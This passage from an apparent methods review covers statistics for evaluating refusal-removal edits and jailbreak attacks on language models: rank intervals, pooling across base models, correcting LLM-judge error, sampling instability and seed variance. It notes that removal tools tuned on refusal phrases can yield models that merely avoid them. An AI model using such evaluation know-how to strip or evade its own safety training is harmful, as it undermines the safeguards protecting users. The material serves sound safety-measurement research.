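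The ordinary bootstrap gives misleading rank intervals when methods are tied or nearly so. If ten methods are equally good, one will still come first by luck. The resampled scores centre on the observed ones, so they carry over its lucky lead and seldom place it near the bottom. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*), bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them.

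*SOTA or Luck?* remedies this by drawing fewer tasks than the test contains, 268 instead of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller resamples are noisier, so small observed leads no longer decide the order. No general rule exists for choosing the resample size, so it is partly a matter of judgement. The approach is also impractical for resampling runs when each method has only five.

Neuhof and Benjamini build each method's rank interval from pairwise tests instead. They count how many other methods are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, using Holm's correction. If two of the other four methods are significantly better and one is significantly worse, the interval is 3 to 4. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time, with or without ties. With few runs, few differences are significant, so the intervals can be wide.

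Ranking also inflates the winner's score, for the same reason that the best of several seeds looks better than the method's average. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this inflation by measuring how far the winner's score in each resample exceeds the same system's score on the full test, then scaling the excess down to allow for the smaller resamples. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimate is 0.9 pp, which is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the leaderboard's top score in 2025. To test the method, the researchers ranked systems on half of each test's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 tests, correcting for this inflation reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 pp.

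An ordinary rank interval is valid for a single check of the data. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times as results came in. Intervals designed to be wrong in 5% of studies were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of them. Researchers who update a ranking after every new seed need intervals designed for repeated checking.

### Combining scores over many tasks

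Reinforcement learning researchers often run each method a few times on dozens of tasks and report one overall score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined this practice using 100 runs of each of several algorithms on 26 Atari games. They scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Results from small samples of these runs varied enough to change which algorithm looked better. Their recommendations include the following three tools.

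The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme scores can dominate the mean but not the interquartile mean, which also varies less than the median. When the researchers raised one algorithm's scores artificially by 25%, they needed about 25 runs per game to show the improvement with the median, and far fewer with the interquartile mean.

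The probability of improvement is P(A > B), the chance that a run of A beats a run of B, averaged over all tasks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several published improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so a method that leads by 1% on every task scores the same as one that leads by 100%.

The stratified bootstrap draws runs with replacement within each task, so every resample has the same tasks and the same number of runs on each. With ten runs per game, its 95% intervals for the overall score contained the true score close to 95% of the time, but with three runs they were too narrow. When two methods' intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference. With five runs, the interval for one algorithm's lead over another was 0.01 to 0.21.

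The interquartile mean can hide failed runs. *SUN* (2026), which introduces a method for exploring unfamiliar environments, reports that one version of the method ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median coverage. That version collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean discarded those runs. According to *SUN*, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the measure because it describes typical performance without being driven by extreme runs. But in *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) prefer the ordinary mean when a method must work reliably on every problem, because it includes the worst runs.

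The choice between the mean and the interquartile mean matters for refusal removal. Suppose a method is run twice on each of four base models, and the resulting models refuse 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 40 and 85% of prompts. The mean is 18.5% and the interquartile mean is 4.5%. The interquartile mean better describes a typical run, but it leaves out the 40% and 85% results, which would matter most to an auditor checking how often safety training survives. If both results came from the same base model, the interquartile mean would include none of that model's runs.

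Jordan and colleagues also tested bootstrap intervals, with the stricter requirement that the intervals for all the algorithms' means be correct at once. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 simple environments, treated those results as the truth, and drew smaller studies from them. Meeting the requirement took between 10 and 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, depending on how they weighted the environments, and identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands. These findings are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who checked one algorithm's overall score at a time, which is an easier target. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an intermediate case, a single task with occasional extreme results, where the percentile bootstrap needed about 20 runs.

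The stratified bootstrap treats the tasks as fixed. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games to estimate how the algorithms would do on different games, the intervals became much wider.

### The base model as the unit of evidence

The same question arises when researchers test refusal-removal methods on several base models. To compare the methods on those models, they need only enough runs and prompts on each. But if they claim that one method is better on language models in general, they are treating the base models as a sample, and each model counts as a single observation.

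*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. It compares 15 language models on 57 school and professional subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. Treating every answer as a separate unit gave 570,000 units per model, and the models looked clearly separated. With the 57 subjects as units, the rank intervals overlapped, so any of three models could have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but only the analysis by subject supports a claim about new subjects.

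Studies of refusal removal rarely have 57 base models. Suppose method A beats method B on all four models in a study. If the methods were equally good, each would be equally likely to win on any given model, so the chance of the same method winning on all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. This is the p-value of a two-sided sign test. Testing more prompts makes it clearer which method won on each model, but the p-value stays at 0.125. If one method wins on every model, the p-value is 0.063 with five models and 0.031 with six.

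More runs on the same base models don't help either, once the winner on each is clear. Knopov and Shvai point out that if a method happens to suit a particular test set, that advantage doesn't shrink with more runs and doesn't show up in the spread between runs. A method can suit a particular base model in the same way.

A t interval over the per-model differences uses their sizes as well as their signs, so it can give stronger evidence from four models, but it assumes the differences follow a bell curve. Both approaches also assume the base models are independent. Two sizes of one developer's model probably had similar safety training, so they may provide little more evidence than one. Testing four models from different developers is therefore better than testing four from the same family.

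### Pooling results and predicting a new model

The sign test gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. Dietterich noted that such tests ignore the uncertainty of each comparison and left the problem to future research. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they combine clinical trials, and they usually solve it with random-effects pooling.

Let d_i be the difference between two methods on base model i, and s_i its standard error, including variation between runs. The random-effects model assumes that the true difference on each base model varies around an average μ with a standard deviation of τ, which measures heterogeneity, or how much the effect really changes from one model to another. The estimate of μ is a weighted average,

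μ̂ = Σ w_i d_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/(s_i² + τ²).

If τ is zero, precise results get much more weight than imprecise ones. As τ grows, the weights become nearly equal, because even a perfect measurement on one base model provides little evidence about the others.

When all the standard errors equal s, the estimate of τ² is the variance of the observed differences minus s², or zero if the result is negative. The table compares two invented studies of four base models, each with s = 2 pp. A positive difference means method B's models refuse more often than method A's.

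| | Similar effects | Opposite effects |
|---|---|---|
| Differences on the four models | 10, 8, 6, 4 pp | 18, 12, 3, −5 pp |
| Average | 7 pp | 7 pp |
| 95% interval for these four models only | 5 to 9 pp | 5 to 9 pp |
| Estimated τ | 1.6 pp | 9.9 pp |
| 95% interval for the average over similar models | 3 to 11 pp | −9 to 23 pp |
| 95% prediction interval for a new model | 0 to 14 pp | −28 to 42 pp |

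The interval for these four models is the same in both studies because it includes only measurement error. The interval for the average over similar models is μ̂ ± t·√((τ² + s²)/4), where t is 3.18 for four models. The prediction interval for the true difference on one new base model is

μ̂ ± t·√(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of μ̂. As in the prediction interval for a single run, one term (here τ²) allows for the new case's own variation, and it does not shrink as the study adds base models. With similar effects, the prediction interval just excludes zero (its lower end is 0.4 pp), so method B's models would probably refuse more often on a fifth model too. With opposite effects, the study cannot predict which method's models would refuse more.

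Four base models give only a rough estimate of τ. A test for heterogeneity compares the statistic Σ(d_i − μ̂)²/s² with the number of models minus one, its expected value if τ is zero. With three degrees of freedom, a statistic above 7.8 is significant. The statistic is 5 for the similar effects and 76.5 for the opposite ones. τ may still be above zero for the similar effects, because with so few models the test would miss moderate heterogeneity.

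The prediction interval also assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the observed difference for a fifth model drawn from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it falls within the range of the first four only 60% of the time. Reaching 95% coverage this way would take 39 base models. Neuhof and Benjamini use similar reasoning in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* to predict a method's rank on a new dataset. Even with 51 datasets, the intervals in their example are guaranteed only 45% coverage.

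An average is a poor summary when effects have opposite signs. In the invented study, method B's models refuse 7 pp more often on average, but on one base model they refuse 5 pp less often, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero. An auditor working with that base model would draw the wrong conclusion from the average. The average also depends on which base models the researchers picked. If they replaced the one with the 18 pp difference with another like the one at −5 pp, the average would fall from 7 to about 1 pp. Researchers should show the difference and its interval for every base model beside any pooled figure. Testing whether a feature such as model size explains the reversal requires new base models, because with only four, many features will fit the pattern by chance.

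## Measuring refusal: prompts, judges and repeated sampling

Using more seeds and base models reduces random error, but not errors that affect every run in the same way, such as a judge that labels broken output as compliance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

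They explain the first condition with a medical example. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not show which treatment is better, however many patients it enrolled. Their paper covers prompt-based attacks, not changes to a model's weights, but both conditions apply to any comparison of refusal rates.

### Counting rules

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests that a model fulfills, so it depends on how a study combines several responses to the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another scored 31% on the same model. For the first method, the original researchers generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the request as fulfilled if the judge accepted that response. For the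 second method, they generated one response per request.

If each response succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Changing the counting rule can therefore turn an almost certain failure into an almost certain success for the same request, so we can't tell from the 89% and 31% which method was more effective.

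A one-response success rate can't be converted into a best-of-many rate without knowing how the success probabilities vary between requests. Suppose one model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while another complies with every request 20% of the time. Both have a one-response rate of 20%. If a study counts any success in 50 responses, the first model stays at 20% and the second rises to almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiments. The one-response rate stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

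A best-of-many rate can still be the right quantity to estimate, since someone who wants to misuse a model can ask more than once. But then every method, including a baseline that uses the unaltered requests, needs the same number of responses per request. On one model, Chouldechova and colleagues measured this baseline at 83% with 50 responses per request. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, also with about 50 attempts, though it used a different judge.

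Refusal measurements also need a rule for counting partial answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, a judge labelled 83.1% of one model's responses as refusals, 10.9% as partial answers and 5.9% as compliance. The non-refusal rate, which includes partial answers, was therefore about 17%. Either the compliance rate or the non-refusal rate is a reasonable summary, but readers can't compare one paper's compliance rate with another's non-refusal rate.

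A measured rate also depends on the test settings. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one attack on one model with several defensible versions of the chat format, number format and input filter. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Differences this large could easily hide a difference between two methods tested by separate teams, or be mistaken for one.

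### Which prompts are harmful

A refusal rate is a poor measure of safety if the model has no reason to refuse the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, models answered between 31% and 52% of them, and up to 94% in some categories. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Such prompts also leave little to measure in a study of refusal removal, because the original model already answers many of them.

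The mix of prompts can determine the direction of a result. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) used 972 harmful prompts from five sources to compare older and newer releases of five model families or sizes, after direct edits to their weights meant to remove refusals. In one family, the newer release kept more refusals after one class of edits, but the whole increase came from requests for malicious code. On the public prompt sets, the newer release kept fewer refusals than the older one. An overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, so a paper should also report the rate for each source.

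Test prompts should not overlap with the prompts used to build or tune a method, for the same reason that tuning needs separate development data. Young found that 44 of the 972 prompts exactly or nearly matched prompts in the tuning dataset, and analysed the results with and without them. Beyer and colleagues report that papers often test on subsets of 40 to 159 prompts from a larger set, and that many do not document how they chose them.

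### What judge error does to a rate

Let α be the true share of requests that a model fulfils. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of fulfilled requests that it labels as fulfilled. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unfulfilled requests that it wrongly labels as fulfilled. The observed rate adds the correct labels to the false ones:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

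The same formula works for refusal rates, with refusals as the positives.

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the observed rates differ by 14 percentage points. Their figures imply the following error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
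| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |

Most of the judge's errors on system A are successes scored as failures, while most on system B are failures scored as successes. A larger test or more seeds would make the 14 pp gap look more certain without correcting these errors. Readers can't detect the problem if a paper reports only the judge's overall accuracy.

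Judge error also distorts comparisons when the judge has the same error rates on both systems. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the error rates of system B, that factor is 0.6, so a true difference of 10 pp appears as 6 pp. False positives distort rates near zero the most. If a model truly fulfils 2% of requests and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the observed rate is 6.7%, of which 4.9 pp are false positives.

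Best-of-many counting increases the effect of a judge's false positives. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successful, and these errors are independent, a request with 392 failed responses has a 98% chance of counting as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows the effect in real data. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate could make up to 10,000 attempts per request. It had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

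### Correcting for judge error

Solving the formula for α gives a corrected rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is (46 − 16)/60 for system A and (60 − 30)/60 for system B, so both are 50%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, with both error rates estimated from a calibration set of responses that people have labelled.

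The correction removes bias at the price of more random error. If the test has n independent responses, and the calibration set has m₁ responses that people labelled as fulfilled and m₀ that they labelled as unfulfilled, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[ p(1 − p)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / (TPR − FPR),

where p is the observed rate. Suppose researchers test system B on 400 prompts and label 50 responses of each kind. The standard error of the observed 60% is 2.4 pp, but that of the corrected 50% is 7.6 pp. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 6.6 pp, while four times as many human labels would reduce it to 5.2 pp. If system A gets the same treatment, the difference between the two corrected rates has a standard error of about 11 pp, so only a gap above roughly 21 pp would be significant.

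A bootstrap can include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to label pairs of review comments as similar or different, then corrected the resulting rates for the model's errors. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study resampled the 82 reviewed papers, drew new values for the judge's two error rates from their estimated distributions, and applied the correction formula. The formula gives a negative number when an observed rate is below the judge's false positive rate, and the study set these values to zero. A refusal study would resample runs and prompts instead of papers.

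Calibrating the judge on one model and reusing the result for another saves labelling but can be worse than no correction. If researchers apply system A's error rates to system B, the corrected rate for B is (60 − 16)/60, or 73%, and the false gap grows from 14 to 23 pp. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this kind of failure in real data. Two judges labelled two models' answers to biology and mathematics questions with known answers. In biology, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on one model and 0.09 on the other, and the interval for the second included zero. With a shared calibration, one comparison confidently favoured the wrong model.

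Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's TPR − FPR separately for each model before trusting any correction. When this difference is low, a different estimator works better. It starts with the average of the human labels and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average on the test set and its average on the calibration set. The multiplier is chosen to minimise the variance, so if the judge is useless, the multiplier is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human average. This method needs labelled responses from every model compared.

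### How often judges agree with people

The simplest judge is a keyword rule that searches a response for standard refusal phrases. It always gives the same response the same label, but a response can fail to help without using those phrases, or use one and then help. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that a keyword rule counted too many refusals because it matched stock disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers, while small model judges counted too few because they missed indirect refusals. The study had human labels for only ten prompts.

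Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Young cites an earlier study in which agreement with human labels (κ) was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard (a model trained to moderate chatbot conversations) and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges.

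Raw agreement can be much higher than κ when most responses are refusals. Two model judges in *The Instability of Safety* gave the same label to 89% of 35,040 responses. Because both labelled most responses as refusals, they would have agreed on 71% by chance, and κ was 0.62. One judge found 1,955 cases of full compliance and the other found 2,915, so the compliance rate was about 50% higher with the second judge.

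*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. On the first set, of 400 responses, the best judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The second set left out refusals, which are easy to label, and contained 330 responses, of which 73 were successful jailbreaks. One judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of these responses, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were successes. This works out to 55 correct flags, 30 false flags and 18 missed successes. The judge's measured success rate would be only about 4 percentage points too high, because the false flags and missed successes partly cancel, but they may not cancel in the same way for another model.

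*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports far worse results, based on 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample, where guessing would give 50%, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time for one combination of model and prompting method and 58% for another. These figures don't measure a judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that a different judge had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out obvious refusals and includes many responses that the other judge had wrongly flagged. The results do show that errors vary with the model and the attack, and that a panel of judges can't replace human labels, since the judges were nearly unanimous but often wrong for several kinds of request.

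The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Writing a precise definition into the judge's instructions may not help much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested 13 model judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) and found that the judges rarely changed their verdicts when the study's definition of unsafe content conflicted with what they had learned in training.

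Judges can also mislabel many responses. In *RefusalBench* (2026), one judge labelled 58.1% of responses as empty or off-topic, while two others applied that label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses. When the researchers read the responses, they found long technical answers. A study also needs a rule for responses that the judge fails to label. The script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted failed calls to the judge as safe responses and did not record how many there were, which could make every model look safer. Papers should count these failures separately and report them for each method.

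### Judging edited models

Developers train and validate judges mostly on the output of ordinary models. Removing refusal can produce different kinds of text, such as a cautionary opening followed by a full answer, an evasive reply without a refusal phrase, or repetitive nonsense. If one method produces more of such outputs than another, the judge's error rates will differ between the methods, as in the example of systems A and B.

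Some evidence suggests that refusals are harder to judge in edited models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* found that several model judges undercounted refusals once the responding model had been edited, although it compared them with a stronger model rather than a person. Young cites a study of six unmodified models in which keyword counts stayed within 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge's. By contrast, in an unreviewed report on edited models, keywords found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a model judge found more than 33. Young's own results are less extreme. Keyword counts matched WildGuard's when averaged across models, but the two differed by an average of 7 points on individual models, enough to change the order of two similar methods.

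Some refusal-removal tools choose their settings by counting refusal phrases, so tuning can favour a model that merely avoids those phrases. The same selection effect makes the best of many runs look better than it is. Scoring the chosen model with a different judge on new prompts removes part of the effect. Young used WildGuard as the second judge but notes that nobody has validated it against human labels on edited models.

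Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million responses. The success rates calculated from the two judges' verdicts differed by up to 24% on particular models and up to 25% on particular attacks. The gap varied even among four models derived from the same original. The researchers recommend that people check about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. That sample is large enough to catch a serious failure but, given the standard errors above, too small to correct a rate precisely.

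### Labels that change on a second test

*The Instability of Safety* measured how often text sampling changes a label by testing four models on 876 harmful prompts, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. This share can only be interpreted alongside the number of responses, because more responses give more chances for a change. It also includes changes between refusals and partial answers.

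A single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses for 92.4% of prompts, and the majority of three responses matched it for 95.0%. The paper recommends at least three responses per prompt. This is good advice for labeling each prompt reliably, but one random response per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average refusal rate.

Labels can change even at temperature zero, because of the rounding differences described earlier. In the same study, one model's label changed between seeds for 9.5% of prompts at temperature zero and 19.6% at temperature 1. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) repeated 700 prompts at temperature zero and found that 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals.

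When the wording of a response changes, its correct label often stays the same. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested how labels change when a server processes the same prompts in different batches. In the first experiment, an automatic scorer flagged 63 possible changes, but a reviewer who read them found only 17 real changes in behaviour, about 0.16% of all the responses tested. Most of the rest were refusals in different words. Across 15 models, the share of changed labels ranged from zero to 2.39%. In a further test of 55 flagged cases, 22 changed again with standard software, and none did with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size.

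Such rates matter mainly for small differences. If each label on a 200-prompt test has a 2% chance of flipping, equally often in either direction, the refusal rate typically changes by about 1 pp in a second test. Measured shifts can be larger. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested the same four saved models twice at temperature zero. In one test they gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses to 200 prompts, and in the other they ranked in a different order. At most one response in 100 was identical in the two tests.

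The researchers also had the judge label one set of responses five times. This tests the judge's consistency on fixed text, but not how the refusal rate would change if the models answered again. To cover both, researchers have to generate new responses and judge those.

### Refusing less and answering well

A damaged model may refuse less often only because it no longer writes coherent text. Young's classification therefore separates degenerate responses (empty, repetitive or unreadable) from refusals and compliance, and marks answers cut off by the length limit. *Residual Paving* (2026) uses a judge with separate labels for broken output, refusals, safe reframings of the request, harmful answers and ordinary answers to harmless prompts. A study with only two labels would have to misclassify broken output as refusal or compliance.

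A fluent answer can also be useless. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study Young cites, researchers avoided harmful content by training models to refuse harmless topics, then bypassed the refusals and graded the answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92%.

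Some judges try to measure the quality of answers. StrongReject, one of the six that Mu tested, scores refusals as zero and rates other responses by how specific and convincing they are. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the content was wrong. Scoring quality is closer to measuring practical risk, while counting attempts is closer to measuring whether safety training survived, so a paper should state which it measures.

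Young also gave every model the same five tests of general ability, covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. A drop in these scores after an edit shows that the edit damaged more than refusal. If one method produces a model that refuses less but is also less able than another method's model, refusal rates alone cannot show which is riskier. Good scores on ordinary tasks also do not prove that a model's harmful answers are accurate.

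Harmless prompts are necessary because a model can score well on harmful ones by refusing everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four models 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on matching themes, all in an unusual text format. The models refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful prompts, so they looked almost equally safe. But one refused 99% of the harmless prompts too, while another refused only 30%. The paper's "harm gap", the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless one, was zero for the first model and 61 percentage points for the second.

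The harm gap can also reveal changes that the refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through its published safety training. In the unusual format, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 99% to 94%, which was not significant (p = 0.06). But the harm gap rose by 26 percentage points (95% interval 14 to 38) because the model stopped refusing many of the harmless prompts.

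Harmless prompts also test the judge, since we know without labeling the responses that no attack took place. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge of attack success marked 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless prompts as successful attacks. It was in effect detecting any answer that was not a refusal, so they dropped it and reported no attack success rates.

The same comparison helps to interpret the refusals that remain after refusal removal. Suppose two edited models each refuse 15% of harmful prompts. If the first also refuses 15% of harmless prompts, its refusals no longer depend on harm, or the judge is mislabelling answers to both kinds of prompt. If the second refuses only 1% of harmless prompts, it still distinguishes between the two, and part of its safety training has survived.

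## What repeated runs show about refusal-removal comparisons

Published run-to-run standard deviations for refusal rates and attack success rates range from about 0.5 to 9 percentage points (pp). Two equally good methods, run once each, will differ by 10 pp or more in more than 40% of comparisons if the true standard deviation is 9 pp, but almost never if it is 1 pp.

### Ten conditions run twice

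The larger figure comes from Young's comparison of older and newer models. It used two broad classes of weight edit, direction-based and optimisation-based. A program searches for each edit, partly at random. A run is one complete search, and the seed fixes its random choices.

In the four main pairs of releases, Young ran each of four methods once on each release. This produced 32 edited models and 16 differences between a newer release and an older one. Every model answered the same 972 held-out prompts once. Twelve of the 16 differences were statistically significant when the analysis counted only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Among those 12, the newer release refused more often in eight and less often in four.

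For the fifth pair, which consists of smaller models, Young ran five methods on both releases and repeated all ten conditions with a second seed. The refusal rate changed significantly between seeds in every condition, by a median of 9.4 pp and at most 25.2 pp. The table shows how much more often the newer release refused under each method.

| Difference, first seed | 95% interval from prompts | Difference, second seed |
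|---|---|---|
| 34.1 pp | 30.5 to 37.5 pp | 44.3 pp |
| 21.2 pp | 18.1 to 24.3 pp | 10.6 pp |
| 14.2 pp | 11.6 to 16.9 pp | 0.0 pp |
| 9.7 pp | 6.9 to 12.4 pp | 29.6 pp |
| 4.2 pp | 1.6 to 6.9 pp | 30.1 pp |

In all five comparisons, the second seed's result fell outside the first seed's confidence interval. With the second seed, one clear difference disappeared and the smallest difference became one of the largest. The models from the two seeds also refused different prompts, and their agreement on individual prompts (κ) ranged from 0.08, barely above chance, to 0.79.

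### The standard deviation from ten pairs of runs

Let d be the change in a condition's refusal rate from the first run to the second. If each run varies independently with standard deviation σ, then d has variance 2σ², so d²/2 is an estimate of σ². Averaging these estimates over the ten conditions gives

σ = √(Σdᵢ² / 20).

The ten squared changes add up to about 1,675, so σ is 9.2 pp. The largest change, 25.2 pp, contributes 635 of that total, more than a third.

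Each pair of runs contributes one degree of freedom, for a total of ten. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ uses the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which are 20.5 and 3.25. The interval runs from 9.2 × √(10/20.5) = 6.4 pp to 9.2 × √(10/3.25) = 16.1 pp.

Besides changing the seed, the second runs in three of the ten conditions used smaller batches because the computer had run out of memory. Without those three conditions, Young's estimate falls to 7.2 pp, with an interval of 4.8 to 14.6 pp.

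A difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or 12.9 pp, if the two runs vary independently. They may not, because Young used the same seed for every main run, so some searches began with the same random draws. If shared seeds pushed both releases in the same direction, the difference between them would vary less. The five differences in the table changed by 10 to 26 pp between seeds, which implies a standard deviation of 12.2 pp for one difference. This is close to 12.9 pp, so the shared seeds seem to have reduced the noise only slightly, though five differences are a weak test.

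### How many differences exceed the noise

Young set the threshold at 25.9 percentage points, twice the standard deviation of a difference. Five of the 16 main differences exceed it, one by only 0.1 points. The other seven that looked significant from the prompts alone are small enough that a change of seed could have produced them.

This calculation assumes that σ is the same at every refusal rate, which can't be quite right. A model that refuses 1% of prompts has little room to vary, while one that refuses 50% has a lot. Young therefore tried a second model, in which the effect of the seed is constant on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the refusal rate. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

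σ(p) = 0.83 × p(1 − p),

where 0.83 is the estimate from the same ten pairs. This gives a standard deviation of 20.8 pp at a refusal rate of 50%, 7.5 pp at 10% and 0.8 pp at 1%.

The largest difference was between refusal rates of 3.6% and 65.0%. Their standard deviations are 2.9 and 18.9 pp, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(2.9² + 18.9²) = 19.1 pp and a threshold of 38 pp. The same calculation gives these results for the other four differences.

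| Older release | Newer release | Difference | Threshold, constant spread | Threshold, spread depends on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 65.0% | 61.4 pp | 25.9 pp | 38 pp |
| 33.5% | 68.3% | 34.8 pp | 25.9 pp | 52 pp |
| 6.1% | 40.4% | 34.4 pp | 25.9 pp | 41 pp |
| 47.4% | 74.3% | 26.9 pp | 25.9 pp | 52 pp |
| 26.6% | 0.6% | −26.0 pp | 25.9 pp | 32 pp |

Only the first difference passes both thresholds. The ten pairs of runs fit the two models of the spread almost equally well, so they don't determine whether the right count is five or one. Given the uncertainty in σ, the count could be anywhere from one to five with a constant spread, or from zero to three with the other model. Both also assume that a spread measured on language models with 4 and 7 billion parameters applies to those with 22 to 32 billion. Nobody can check this assumption with only one run per condition for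 the larger language models.

Averaging over methods reduces the run-to-run noise. Each release in a main pair had three direction-based runs, so the average difference over those methods has a run-to-run standard deviation of 9.2 × √(2/3), or 7.5 pp. In one pair this average was 36.9 pp, with a 95% interval of 22.1 to 51.7 pp. It was the only average for a pair and class whose interval excluded zero under both models of the spread, and it would no longer do so if σ were at the top of its range.

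Allowing for variation between runs also changes the conclusion about heterogeneity. Almost all of the variation between the four main pairs looked real when prompt sampling was treated as the only source of error. Once run-to-run variance was included, the estimated share of real variation for the direction-based methods was between 20% and 80%, depending on the scale and how the spread was modeled.

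### A sign that depends on the prompts

More runs would not settle every uncertainty in the study. In the model family where requests for malicious code accounted for the whole increase, the newer release refused 49.3 pp more often on the 200 code prompts and 6.8 pp less often on the 772 public ones, averaged over the direction-based methods. The overall difference is the weighted average,

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 = 4.7 pp.

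Code prompts make up 21% of the list. If they had made up less than 12%, the same models would have given a negative result.

The unedited models of this family show a similar split. The newer release refused 27.0 pp more of the code prompts and 5.7 pp fewer of the public ones, and these differences nearly cancelled out when combined. The 6.8 pp decrease after editing is small compared with the variation between runs, so it could disappear with new seeds. The 49.3 pp increase is much harder to attribute to chance. In another family, the newer release refused 45.2 pp more of the public prompts and 4.8 pp more of the code ones, so it refused more often whatever the mix of prompts.

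### Why rankings of methods were steadier

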